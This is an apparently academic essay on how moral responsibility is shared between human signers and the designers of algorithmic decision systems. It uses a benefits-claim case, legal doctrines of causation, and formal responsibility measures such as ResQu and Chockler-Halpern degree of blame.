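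Green's second step is too strong if it applies to every task. Srinivasan and Thomason's doctors showed that people can catch most of a system's errors in some conditions, and an agency could try to create those conditions. But an agency that writes "a human reviews every decision" into its policy has not shown that its own staff work in such conditions. Green wants the agency to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before it adopts the system. The public could then review and reject the plan.

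This proposal moves the burden from the signer to the deployer, where it seems to belong given the four features of the signer's job. But a public review can become as much of a formality as the officer's signature, especially if the only people who understand the system work for the vendor. Green's argument also doesn't imply that the agency should remove the officer, since a fully automated refusal would leave nobody who could telephone the specialist.

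### Objections

Some signers do have the power to stop the harm, and the idea of a crumple zone can make them look more helpless than they are. If UnitedHealth's description is accurate, a medical director who denies coverage has the patient's records, the training to interpret them and the authority to approve the stay. He would then be responsible for his denials in the ordinary way. Even the Cigna doctors are not much like the officer whose system removed the letter without trace. The officer thought she had read the file, but a doctor who signs a batch of denials within seconds knows she hasn't read any of them. Even if she has little control over the system's output, she decides what to sign, and by signing she tells patients and regulators that a review took place.

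The same is true of the officers who approved Lavender's targets, if Abraham's sources are right. They knew that about one marking in ten was wrong, and that a false marking could get a man and his family killed. Van den Hoven's principle that the effort of checking should be proportional to the possible harm rules out a 20-second check of the target's sex. Their commanders deserve more blame for authorising the procedure, but it's hard to see the officers as merely absorbing blame for a machine.

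A related worry is that the label "moral crumple zone" can excuse carelessness. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Elish treats the driver as a likely crumple zone because people are known to be bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention.

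But the police believed that the driver had been streaming a television show at the time. *What's my role?* (2024), which models who did what in the case, judges her blameworthy for poor monitoring. It also records that Uber failed to monitor whether she was paying attention, because the company had underestimated how much people relax when they trust an automated system. Both judgements seem right. Anyone's attention drifts after hours of uneventful driving, but that is a weaker excuse for a driver who chose to watch a programme than for one who was staring blankly at the road. The outcome is still open to criticism, because prosecutors charged only her, although Uber had decided how many people would be in the car, what the software would disable and whether anyone would check on the driver.

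The concept's most basic limitation is that it describes a pattern of blame without saying who deserves it. Elish acknowledges this. She studies how the public and the press perceive responsibility, leaves legal liability aside, and writes that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island undoubtedly made the accident worse. Yet she defines a crumple zone as a case where people misattribute responsibility, and calling an attribution mistaken requires some view of the correct one. That view has to come from the conditions of control and knowledge. An officer who ignored a notice about eight unread documents may feel like a crumple zone when the agency reprimands her, but the reprimand is fair. Calling someone a crumple zone therefore requires an argument about what she could have known and done.

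Most signers probably fall between the extremes: they are partly at fault but get more blame than they deserve. In these cases the deployer has usually wronged both the people affected by the decision and the signer. An agency that sets a quota of forty-eight claims a day, leaving no time to open the full files, wrongs the claimants who lose benefits as a result. If it then reprimands an officer for not opening one of those files, it also wrongs her, and correcting the man's claim does not remedy that.

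## Do the designers of a curation policy inherit responsibility?

When the claimant complains to the software firm, its staff reply that the program found some documents, and a trained officer read them and refused the claim without anyone forcing her to sign. If this reply is correct, responsibility may pass from the officer to the agency that set her quota, but not to the people who chose the rule that left out the letter.

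Lawyers have worked out this reply in more detail than anyone else, because courts often have to decide whether one person's act ends another person's responsibility for what happens next.

### The broken chain

In a classic passage of their 1959 book on causation, H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that if a second person's intervention is "free, deliberate, and informed", the first person is normally no longer criminally responsible for the result. Lawyers say the second person's act breaks the chain of causation. The firm can turn this into a moral argument.

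1. The officer's signature came after the firm's work and led directly to the refusal.
2. When a later person acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of what she is doing, the outcome is her doing and nobody else's.
3. The officer acted freely, deliberately and with knowledge.
4. So the refusal is her doing, and the firm is not responsible for it.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal cases, traces step 2 to philosophers who thought that an act governed by one person's will cannot also be another person's doing. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this idea when it held that a man who supplied a drug user with a fatal dose had not legally caused the user's death, because the user could have decided not to inject himself. The rule also seems to match how people ordinarily think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*,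 draws on experimental psychology to argue that Hart and Honoré were right to give such weight to human choice.

Hart and Honoré were describing a second person who means to exploit the situation the first has created, such as a thief who walks in through a door that a burglar broke open. The officer is only trying to do her job with the documents she has. But the firm can rely on the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams's broader version of the rule, which covers any sane adult who has full knowledge of what he is doing and is under no pressure from the first person.

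The argument's weak point is step 3. The officer knew she was signing a refusal and knew what a refusal does to a claimant, but she did not know about the letter. Whether her decision was informed depends on which facts she needed to know.

English judges faced a similar question in the case of Field, who secretly drugged an older man for months to make him believe he was losing his mind. One evening, hoping to kill him, Field urged him to drink a lot of whisky, and the man died from the alcohol combined with a sedative. The trial judge told the jury that the victim's choice to drink could protect Field only if the victim knew that Field meant the drink to kill him. The Court of Appeal agreed, comparing the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

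*Novus Actus and Beyond* accepts that Field was responsible but rejects the comparison. The swimmer goes out because he believes help is at hand, but the drinker knew exactly what whisky was, and people don't drink in company for safety.

The officer is more like the swimmer. She refused for lack of evidence, but four thin documents show a lack of evidence only if the rest of the file contains nothing better. If the screen presented them as the whole file, she unknowingly relied on a failed search. A notice reading "showing 4 of 12 documents" would have made her more like the drinker, because she would have known she was deciding without most of the file.

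In extreme cases, lawyers call the second person an innocent agent. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* discusses a government department that took young offenders on a trip, during which the offenders vandalised some yachts. If the department had deceived them into thinking that the yachts were supposed to be vandalised, a criminal court would treat the department as having done the damage directly. A firm that knowingly presented a partial file as complete would be in a similar position.

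Step 3 is about what the officer knew, and a careless omission leaves her knowing no more than a deliberate one would. Most firms don't deceive anyone on purpose, and a careless omission is less serious than a lie, so a firm's good faith may reduce its blame. But the argument that her signature broke the chain still fails.

### When the system predicts the signer

Step 2 also has a problem, which becomes more serious if the firm uses an adaptive advice policy. The philosopher Joel Feinberg criticised Hart and Honoré for treating a voluntary act as the start of a new chain, since people cause one another's voluntary acts all the time. He proposed that the more expectable the later act is, the less likely it is to cut off the earlier person's responsibility, whether or not it is voluntary. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, Feinberg's examples suggest two ways an act can be expectable.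 It may be what people generally do in that situation, or the earlier person may know something about the later one's habits.

The refusal was predictable, since almost any competent officer would have refused the claim on those four documents. An adaptive advice policy also uses knowledge of the individual officer. If the firm's records show that she follows nine recommendations out of ten, its staff can expect her to refuse at least nine times out of ten when the screen displays "refuse", before she has opened the file. Feinberg thought that an act belongs more to the person who performs it if only a slight push was needed. But *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that someone who consciously exploits another person's known weaknesses can't excuse himself by saying that it took only a slight push.

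Predicting a choice doesn't make it any less free. A waiter may know that a regular customer will order the fish, and she still chooses it. Likewise, the firm does nothing to the officer merely by recording how often she follows advice. But suppose the waiter leaves the fish off the menu on days when he wants to sell the beef, because he knows she will then order the beef. She still orders freely, but he is partly responsible for what she eats. Similarly, the firm is partly responsible for the officer's decision once it uses its prediction of her behaviour to choose what she sees.

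How much weight expectability deserves is a matter of judgement, and juries do not always give it as much as Feinberg would. In 2015 a woman named Wallace poured acid over her former lover, leaving him in constant pain. When doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. The Court of Appeal allowed a murder charge to go to the jury, which had to decide whether his choice to die had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury convicted Wallace only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. *Novus Actus and Beyond* considers the causal link as clear as it could be, since he chose death only because his life had been completely ruined. The care he took over his choice may have influenced the jurors, but unlike the benefits officer, he also knew everything relevant to his decision.

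These replies show that the officer's signature doesn't automatically protect the firm. To hold the firm responsible, the claimant also needs a positive argument.

### Foreseeable harm

The simplest argument for holding the firm responsible is that it helped bring about the refusal, could foresee harm of this kind, and could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains why foresight matters. Someone who can foresee a bad result has a reason not to act in the way that leads to it. It would be unfair to hold the result against someone who lacked that reason because she could not foresee it.

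A firm that can foresee its system's error rate has a reason to change the design, even if it cannot foresee individual errors. An engineer who learns that one refusal in 500 will result from an omitted letter has good reason to show a list of omitted documents on the screen. Knowing the claimant's name would tell her whose file to correct but would hardly strengthen her reason to change the design.

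The fact that the agency, the scanning clerk and the officer also contributed does little to excuse the firm. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argues that in such cases it is better to hold people personally responsible, based on what each caused and chose, than to blame whoever is at the top or everyone collectively. The engineer who decided against the list is responsible for that decision no matter how many others were involved.

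The best objection is that foreseeable contribution covers too much. The company that made the scanner and the company that sold the agency its computers could also foresee that the scanner would sometimes misread a letterhead. The UK Supreme Court dealt with a comparable problem in Hughes's case. Hughes was driving without a licence or insurance when an oncoming car swerved onto his side of the road. The other driver, who was exhausted and high on heroin, died. Parliament had made it an offence to cause a death by driving without a licence or insurance, and the accident would not have happened if Hughes had stayed at home. The court still held that he had not caused the death, because there was nothing wrong with the way he drove.

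By analogy, the claimant has to identify something wrong with the design and show that it led to the missing letter. Keeping training files longer than privacy rules allowed would be wrong, but it would have nothing to do with the refusal. If the firm had never tested whether its policy found specialists' letters, that fault would be connected to the refusal. This narrower argument covers the scanner company only if its machine was defective, but it still covers the firm in most versions of the claims case.

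The firm may reply that its policy prevents more wrong refusals than it causes. Suppose that before the agency bought the system, tired officers reading whole files wrongly refused 600 of every 10,000 claimants, and that with the system they wrongly refuse 400. The policy has saved 300 people from a wrong refusal, but it has caused wrong refusals for 100 others, including the claimant, who would all have received their benefits under the old practice.

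The firm can justify choosing its policy over the old practice, but if it could have built something better, its policy should be compared with that instead. Suppose that adding a list of omitted documents would have cut the policy's wrong refusals from 400 to 330. The firm can't defend the extra 70 errors by pointing to the overall improvement, because the list would have kept that improvement and avoided them. If no feasible design would have produced fewer than 400, the claimant has no good reason to blame the firm for its choice, although he can still ask it to explain what happened and help put it right.

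### Designs that nobody else can check

A second argument, from business ethics, starts from the fact that every way of making decisions produces mistakes, so someone must be able to find them, judge whether they are tolerable and correct them. A designer can build a system that lets the signer or the deployer do this. If she instead builds one whose workings nobody outside her firm can examine, she takes on that job herself, and her firm becomes responsible for the mistakes that nobody else could catch.

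This argument holds even if the firm foresaw no particular problem. Someone who locks the only door to a pump room and keeps the only key becomes responsible for checking the pump, even if he never expected it to fail. Likewise, a firm whose policy removes documents without trace is responsible for checking what it removes, because no one else can.

The signer is a trained professional, but her training doesn't help her notice that a letter she has never heard of is missing. Professional skill justifies relying on her only to catch errors that the skill enables her to detect.

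The contract between the firm and the agency can't settle what the firm owes the claimant, because it binds only those two, and the claimant never agreed that the firm could hide documents from the person deciding his case. One could object that people don't acquire responsibilities by accident. The firm sold a product, its contract left every decision to the agency, and the agency could have bought a more open system or none at all. If the agency knew that it couldn't inspect the policy, it accepted the risk. This objection has some force against the claim that the firm has taken over the whole task, because a deployer that buys a system it can't check has also failed its claimants.

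A firm might escape responsibility too easily by adding a "view all" button and declaring that officers can now check everything, while ignoring that they have no time to use it. The argument works only if officers have a real chance to check. That depends partly on working conditions that the agency controls, but a firm that designs its screens for officers with ten minutes per claim knows what they can do in that time, so adding a button that would take an hour to use properly doesn't return the task to them.

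### The designer as an adviser

People had to decide how much responsibility advisers bear long before computers existed. Ministers to the Chinese emperors could reportedly expect to be pickled in brine when a decision went badly. In *The Responsibility of Advisers*, Thompson (2004) contrasts their position with the common modern assumption that an adviser has no responsibility for what an official decides on his advice. People defend this assumption by claiming that the adviser didn't cause the decision, didn't intend its bad results, or was only doing an adviser's job. Thompson thinks each claim contains something worth keeping but wrongly treats one aspect of the relationship as the only test of responsibility.

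The firm can truthfully say that the officer decided, that nobody at the firm wanted to harm the claimant, and that it only sells decision support. None of this would protect a human assistant who searched the file and gave the officer four documents but carelessly left out the specialist's letter. She would share responsibility for the refusal even though the officer signed it, and her good intentions would only make her less blameworthy. On this argument, the firm does the assistant's work through software and should answer for it in the same way.

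The lenient modern assumption normally excuses advisers, but as Thompson describes it, an adviser is still responsible if he deceives the official or does some other wrong that she can't be expected to allow for. A hidden omission is hard to allow for, so even on this view the firm would be responsible if it carelessly removed the letter without trace.

The analogy has an important flaw, because the assistant had this man's file in her hands and could have seen that the letter mattered. The firm's staff never saw it and only set a rule for thousands of files, so they didn't advise the officer about this claimant. A better comparison is a chief of staff who decides which papers reach a minister. If he orders his clerks to discard anything more than two years old, and a vital letter is three years old, he is responsible for its absence even though he never read it. He would be more clearly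 at fault for careless reading if he had handled the letter, but his rule affects every decision the minister makes.

The comparison also suggests a limit to the firm's responsibility. A chief of staff who supplies complete papers is not responsible if the minister adopts a cruel policy. Similarly, if the law demands more medical evidence than most sick people can obtain, the firm isn't responsible for refusals based on a complete and accurate file, unless it helped write the law or had reason to refuse the work. Thompson expects any general theory of advisers' responsibility to come from studying particular kinds of adviser one at a time, and the maker of a document filter is a rather unusual kind.

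### Responsibility without fault

All these arguments weaken when the firm has taken reasonable care. In the version where the scanning software misread the hospital's letterhead as a pharmacy advertisement, there may have been no careless omission. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that designers have duties to the victim even then.

Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Nobody need blame the parents, but they should apologise, help clean up and make sure the cousin is all right. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would have misunderstood what it is to be a parent. Goetze calls the relationship behind such duties moral entanglement. It exists when it is unclear where a person's own agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. The parents have shaped the child, but nobody can say how much of what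 the child did comes from them.

Goetze thinks that designers are entangled with their systems in this way. The firm's staff set the objective, chose the training data, wrote the reward function (the score that the algorithm learns to maximise), adjusted the settings and judged when the training was complete. The firm may reply that its staff set an objective and the algorithm made every selection after that, but this leaves out their other choices. Suppose they stopped training when the policy found 95% of the documents that past officers had cited. They would have decided how thorough the search would be, accepting that it would miss one cited document in twenty, without deciding anything about this letter.

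Someone entangled with a harm takes on some of the duties that a culpable person would have. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a shorter essay by Goetze on the Blog of the APA, applies this idea to a system that assesses loan applications. The system's developers should be available to explain its decisions, apologise for its errors and correct them where they can. If nobody can explain how it decides, they should replace it. The essay gives the same duties to the bank employees who deploy and maintain the system.

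These duties would help the claimant a lot. After the scanning error, the officer can apologise but cannot explain why the letter disappeared. Only someone with access to the policy can find out why and check which other claimants lost documents in the same way. Entanglement also entitles designers to some credit when a system does well, as parents are entitled to some pride in a child. A firm that advertises how many claimants its software has helped therefore cannot easily deny responsibility for those it has harmed.

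The best objection is that entanglement could let a culpable designer apologise when he deserves a sanction. Goetze starts from cases in which no human being is clearly to blame, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap. If that is right, someone may be to blame in those cases. The claimant should therefore ask whether the firm was at fault before turning to entanglement, and treat the duties to explain and repair as the least it owes him, whatever the answer.

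Another difficulty is that Goetze's account gives people stronger reasons to take responsibility when the connection matters more to their identity. A developer who loves her job would then owe the claimant more than a bored contractor who wrote the same code, which seems backwards. Computing also lacks the strong professional identity that medicine has. A programmer expelled from a computing association can carry on working, unlike a doctor expelled from the profession for malpractice. Goetze's other reason, that designers are in the best position to anticipate and correct problems, is a firmer basis for the duty because it doesn't depend on how they feel about their work.

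### Four designers of the claims system

The arguments lead to different conclusions depending on what the firm built and why. Suppose four firms each sold the agency a different system, and in each case the officer signed the same wrong refusal without reading the letter.

One firm built a fixed ranking that lists all twelve documents newest first for every officer and every claimant, which puts the specialist's letter eleventh. The firm could have foreseen which documents would come last and that some officers would stop before reaching them. Putting the newest first was a poor choice for disability claims if the most thorough medical reports tend to be older. But the agency could read the rule before it bought the system, and the officer could learn it in a minute and scroll down. The broken-chain argument is fairly strong here, because she knew what she had not read. The firm deserves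 some criticism for the order, but most of the responsibility lies with the officer, or with the agency if it left her no time to scroll.

Another firm sold an adaptive advice policy designed for accuracy. Its model predicted that specialists' letters would mislead this officer, because in past cases she had given too much weight to letters that proved unreliable, so it withheld this one. This firm has much more responsibility for the refusal than the firm with the fixed ranking, because its system singled out the letter to withhold based on how it predicted she would react. She couldn't take this into account unless someone had told her.

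That doesn't make the firm more blameworthy. If its policy reduces wrong refusals and no equally accurate policy would have shown her the letter, the firm may have a good justification, and it can take credit for the claimants the policy helped. It still has to be able to give that justification to this claimant. It is to blame if it estimated her reactions carelessly, for example by ignoring how well she tells good advice from bad, or if it concealed from her that the system withholds documents. Even if telling her would spoil the effect, a gain in accuracy is a weak excuse for letting her sign decisions under a false belief about her own evidence.

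The third firm also predicts the officer's reactions, but it uses the predictions to raise the refusal rate, because the agency wants to save money. Suppose its system would recommend refusal on 500 of 1,000 claims and approval on the other 500. Left to herself, the officer refuses 60% of the claims on which it would recommend refusal and 20% of the rest. She follows 90% of the advice she sees and otherwise decides as she would have done alone. If the system displays all its advice, she refuses about 490 claims:

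500 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) + 500 × (0.1 × 0.2) = 480 + 10

If it shows only its recommendations to refuse, she refuses about 580, because she now gets no advice on the claims that the system would approve, and she refuses 20% of those herself:

500 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) + 500 × 0.2 = 480 + 100

All 90 extra refusals are on claims that the system rated as deserving approval. Yet every recommendation on the screen is honest, so an auditor who read only the advice officers saw would find nothing wrong with it.

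This firm is the most blameworthy of the four. Lawyers say that intended consequences are never too remote, and *Novus Actus and Beyond* offers a justification. Someone who aims at a forbidden result already has enough reason to stop, so he can't complain that it came about in a surprising way or that somebody else took the last step. The firm might answer that it aimed only at refusals, which are lawful, but it chose to withhold exactly the advice that would have prevented wrong ones, so it knew that it was depriving entitled people of money to meet a target. The agency is to blame for its request, but the request doesn't excuse the firm.

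The fourth firm did what the argument about uncheckable designs requires. Its system showed four documents and had a button that opened the full file, and the firm warned in the manual that the selection sometimes missed important evidence. A manager at the agency read the warning and disabled the button because officers were taking too long. The broken-chain argument is strongest here, although the manager's act breaks the chain, not the officer's. The manager acted freely, after deliberation, and with the relevant information, so the firm may bear little responsibility.

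The firm could still have some responsibility, depending on how it treated the switch. *Causation in the Law* suggests that a person bears more of the risk for what he gives others a reason to do than for what he gives them an opportunity to do. A setting buried in a menu gives the manager only an opportunity. If the firm's sales staff had promoted the switch as a way to close 20% more claims a day, they would have given the manager a reason to use it. If the firm learns that nine out of ten agencies turn the button off, the next agency's choice is expectable in Feinberg's sense, and the firm ought to remove the switch or require the system to list what it has left out.

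### Why responsibility is not a fixed sum

People often discuss cases like these as though there were a fixed amount of responsibility, so that the more the firm bears, the less the officer does. *Causation in the Law* calls the corresponding idea about causes the displacement view, and observes that on this view the best defence is to accuse someone else.

Blame isn't divided among the people responsible in the way damages are. If the claimant lost £6,000 in benefits, he should get £6,000 in total, so every pound the firm pays is a pound that the agency doesn't. But if a man hires a killer to shoot someone, the man is plainly responsible for the death, and the killer is no less to blame than if he had acted for himself. Courts also hold more than one person responsible for the same death. When a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer negligently shoots the hostage dead, the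 officer's conduct can be bad enough for civil liability while the gunman remains criminally responsible.

We can test the idea in the claims case by changing the firm's conduct while keeping the officer's situation the same. Suppose her screen reads "showing 4 of 12 documents", and she has time to look at the rest but doesn't bother. In one version the firm tested its policy with great care, and in another its staff knew that the policy often dropped specialists' letters and told nobody. The officer knew and did the same things in both versions, so she deserves the same blame in both. The firm's misconduct in the second version adds to the total blame without reducing hers.

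If the firm's misconduct is removing the notice, the officer becomes less blameworthy because she doesn't know that anything is missing. This can look like a transfer of blame to the firm, but she would be equally excused if a power cut had wiped the notice from her screen and nobody was at fault. Her responsibility falls when her own knowledge or control falls, and the designer often happens to be the person who reduced it.

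Defenders of the displacement view can point out that we usually ask who caused something because we want an explanation, and a list of everyone who contributed isn't much use as one. Hart and Honoré accepted that many people and things may contribute to a result, but they thought that we stop tracing its explanation back once we reach a new and independent cause. It might also be unfair to give the officer, two managers and six engineers each the full blame for one wrong refusal, because the combined sanctions might be far out of proportion to the harm.

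What is worth mentioning in an explanation depends on who is asking. An agency that wants to train its staff will mention the officer's failure to open the file, and a regulator of software will mention the missing letter. Neither explanation shows that the other person was blameless. The worry about fairness is more serious, but it doesn't show that blame has a fixed total. Each person should answer for what she did, and six engineers who each made a small mistake deserve small sanctions because the mistakes were small, not because there were six engineers.

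The displacement view does describe a proper handover quite well. A nurse who tells her replacement everything about a patient at the end of her shift is not responsible if the replacement then forgets the patient's medicine. Her responsibility ends because she passed on the information along with the task and the replacement was able to act on it. If she had left out the patient's allergy, she would remain responsible for a reaction to the wrong medicine, even though somebody else gave it. A designer who wants to hand responsibility to the signer has to meet the same standard.

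## Measuring each party's share

Even if blame has no fixed total, it would help to know how much the officer and the firm each contributed to the refusal. An agency that pays officers to sign decisions might want to know how much the officers affect the outcomes, and a regulator might want to compare two designs of the same screen. Engineers and computer scientists have proposed ways to calculate these contributions, and two of them fit the claims case fairly well.

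### What the system leaves undecided

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's share of an outcome as the part of its uncertainty that remains once we know everything the automated system contributed. They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a decision X can come out in several ways, each with probability p, its entropy in bits is

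H(X) = −Σ p × log2(p)

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X when we know Y. The person's share is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y1, …, Ym, Ya, Ys) / H(Z)

Z is the final action. Y1 to Ym are the facts the system collects, Ya is its analysis of them (the probability it gives to each possible state of the world), and Ys is the action it selects. The human's share is 0 if these variables completely determine Z and 1 if Z is independent of them. When a system only passes a classification Y to a person, who chooses the action X, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X).

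Suppose the claims system recommends an action on every claim, refusals and grants are equally likely, and the officer departs from the recommendation at random 5% of the time. Before we know the recommendation, the uncertainty about her decision is 1 bit. Afterwards it is

−0.95 × log2(0.95) − 0.05 × log2(0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

so her share is about 0.29. If she departs 25% of the time, it is about 0.81. These figures are much higher than the departure rates because entropy depends on how unpredictable she is, and even a few unexplained departures make her considerably less predictable.

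The example also shows a fault in the measure. The officer could produce her 5% by rolling a twenty-sided die and doing the opposite of the recommendation whenever it lands on 1, and she would still score 0.29 without exercising any judgement. An officer who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, since her decisions would be perfectly predictable from the recommendations.

Douer and Meyer assume no internal noise, and in their worked application the person is rational and has information of her own. Under those assumptions, any part of her decisions that the system's output doesn't explain reflects something she knew. But real officers get tired and click the wrong button, and a table of recommendations and decisions doesn't show which departures from the recommendations were mistakes and which came from an officer's own knowledge.

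Suppose a careful officer reads her four documents closely and overrules the recommendation on 5% of claims, always because the documents support a different decision. If we condition only on the recommendation, her share is 0.29, the same as for an officer who overrules 5% of claims at random by rolling a die. But the full formula also conditions on the facts the system collected, including the contents of the documents. Someone who knew those facts and how she reasons could predict every one of her decisions, so her share falls to 0. The other officer's share stays at 0.29 because the documents don't help predict the rolls.

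That 0 is accurate in the sense that the careful officer has added no information the system did not already hold. To score higher, she would need a source of her own, such as a telephone call to the claimant. But if the agency replaced her with someone who signed whatever the screen recommended, 50 decisions in every 1,000 would change. Her reasoning makes that difference, but it does not raise her score.

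The model is more useful for showing how little responsibility a person with a formal role can have. Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon system that classifies targets and needs a person's approval to fire. When the system's sensitivity, its ability to tell targets from other objects, is more than double the person's, a perfectly rational operator's share of responsibility drops below 20%. They conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be futile.

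That result assumes that the designers and the operator value the possible outcomes alike. When the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, her share is under 10% if she and the designers agree, but between 40% and 50% if the system's threshold for recommending action is more than ten times higher or lower than hers. An officer who knew that her agency had ordered a system tuned to increase refusals should therefore give its recommendations less weight. But the calculation assumes she knows this, and the firm that built the system had no reason to tell her.

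### How people judged their own contribution

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a test of the model in which 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a population of shorter, intact items or longer, defective ones. A red or green light showed how a system had classified it. For half the students the two populations were easy to tell apart, and for the other half they overlapped heavily. Every student worked with both an accurate system and a less accurate one, and then rated from 1 to 7 how far their decisions had been their own.

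| Student's own ability | System | Share predicted for a rational person | Share measured | Self-rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' ratings followed their measured shares fairly closely, so they had a reasonable sense of when the system contributed most to the decision. They also rated another person in the same position much as they rated themselves.

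In the second row of the table, students who could barely tell the rectangles apart kept nearly half the decision for themselves, when they should have left almost all of it to the accurate system. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, against 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by copying the light. Most of their extra "responsibility" was poor judgement, a milder form of the fault of the officer with the die. An agency that set its officers a target for this measure could easily make their decisions worse.

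A follow-up analysis found that the students' opinion of the system influenced their self-ratings more than their measured share did. If officers are similar, a firm that advertises its software as highly accurate may make them feel less responsible, however much they contribute. But the self-ratings came from questions about relying on the system, such as whether the student could have performed as well without it. The ratings show how people judge their influence, which may differ from how much blame they would accept.

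### Scoring a single refusal

A share averaged over many decisions can't settle a complaint about one of them. It also requires the officer and the system to behave consistently over time, so it is unreliable while she is still learning or when she is exhausted. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two further measures for a single past event. Their motivating example is UBS, the Swiss bank that lost over $2 billion to an unauthorised trader in 2011. The chief executive resigned after an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems. Douer and Meyer ask whether someone who ignores a warning that proves correct should always have to resign.

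One measure compares three estimates of the probability that something is true: one based on all the available information, one based only on the system's information, and one based only on what the person found out herself. Her share of the information is high if the full estimate is close to her own and far from the system's. In one example, a system's alarm puts the probability of a fault at 72%, while the operator's own observation puts it at 1%. Combining the two properly gives 8%, and her share of the information is 79%. She ignores the alarm, but there is a fault.

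The other measure is how reasonable the operator's action was, given what she knew. It is e^U for the action she chose divided by e^U for the best action available, where U is the expected value of an action. Her decision to ignore the alarm scores 1, the maximum, even though it turned out badly.

The benefits officer's only information came from the system, so her share of the information is 0. Suppose the four documents leave a 0.05 probability that the claimant is eligible. If a correct decision is worth 1 point, a wrong grant −1 and a wrong refusal −2, the expected value of refusing is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85, and that of granting is 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.90. An option's score is e raised to the power of its expected value minus that of the best option, so refusing scores 1 and granting would have scored e^(−1.75), or about 0.17.

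This measure fixes some of the average share's problems, since the officer with the die would now score badly whenever the die overruled good evidence. The careful officer gets credit for acting sensibly on a partial file. But the officer who saw "showing 4 of 12 documents" and didn't click also scores 1, because the measure covers only how she used the information she had, not whether she should have looked for more. The scores also depend on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the preferences unchanged but lowers the score for granting from 0.17 to almost 0.

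### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern measure responsibility by how close an outcome came to depending on a particular act. An act that was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. Otherwise the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that act. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winning voters has a degree of 1.

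If the officer in the claims case would have granted the claim had she seen the letter, the wrong refusal depended on both her signature and the firm's omission of the letter. Changing either one alone would have prevented the refusal, so k is 0 and the officer and the firm each have a degree of responsibility of 1. The measure does not divide responsibility between them.

Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, the officer's later choice does not automatically stop the firm from being a cause. Hart and Honoré discuss a man who drops a lit cigarette near a forest and another who deliberately pours oil on the dying flames. They hold that only the second man caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern count the first man as a cause too, if the second would not have started a fire without seeing the flames.

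What separates the officer from the firm is knowledge, which enters through the degree of blame. This is the expected degree of responsibility, taken over the situations the agent considered possible before acting:

degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation) × (probability the agent gave that situation)

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

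The outcome to explain is the agency's refusal of an eligible man. When the officer signs the refusal, she thinks the probability that he is eligible is 0.05. Her signature's degree of responsibility is 1 if he is eligible and 0 if he is not, because then there is no wrong refusal. Her degree of blame is her expected degree of responsibility, which is 0.05.

The firm has better information about claims like this one. Suppose it knows from its records that when the system omits a supportive specialist's letter, the officer refuses with probability 0.9, and that 0.6 of such claimants are eligible. If she is equally likely to refuse eligible and ineligible claimants, the probability that the omission leads to a wrong refusal is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Assuming she would have granted the claim had she seen the letter, the omission's degree of responsibility for each wrong refusal is 1, and the firm's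 degree of blame is 0.54.

The result depends on that assumption. If the letter would have changed the minds of only half the officers who refuse without it, the firm's degree of blame drops to 0.27. A firm could check the assumption by comparing officers who saw such a letter with officers who did not, as Giacchetta and colleagues do.

### Whose knowledge to put into the formula

The figure of 0.05 reflects what the officer actually believed. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care more about what someone should have known. Their example is a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 given his actual beliefs, but high given what he would have known if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

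An officer who ignored the notice about eight unread documents is in a similar position. If she had opened the file and read the letter, she might have put the probability of eligibility at 0.9. Her degree of blame for refusing would then be 0.05 based on her actual beliefs, or 0.9 based on the beliefs she might have had after reading the letter. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use. That depends on whether she ought to have opened the file, which is the question people wanted the number to help answer.

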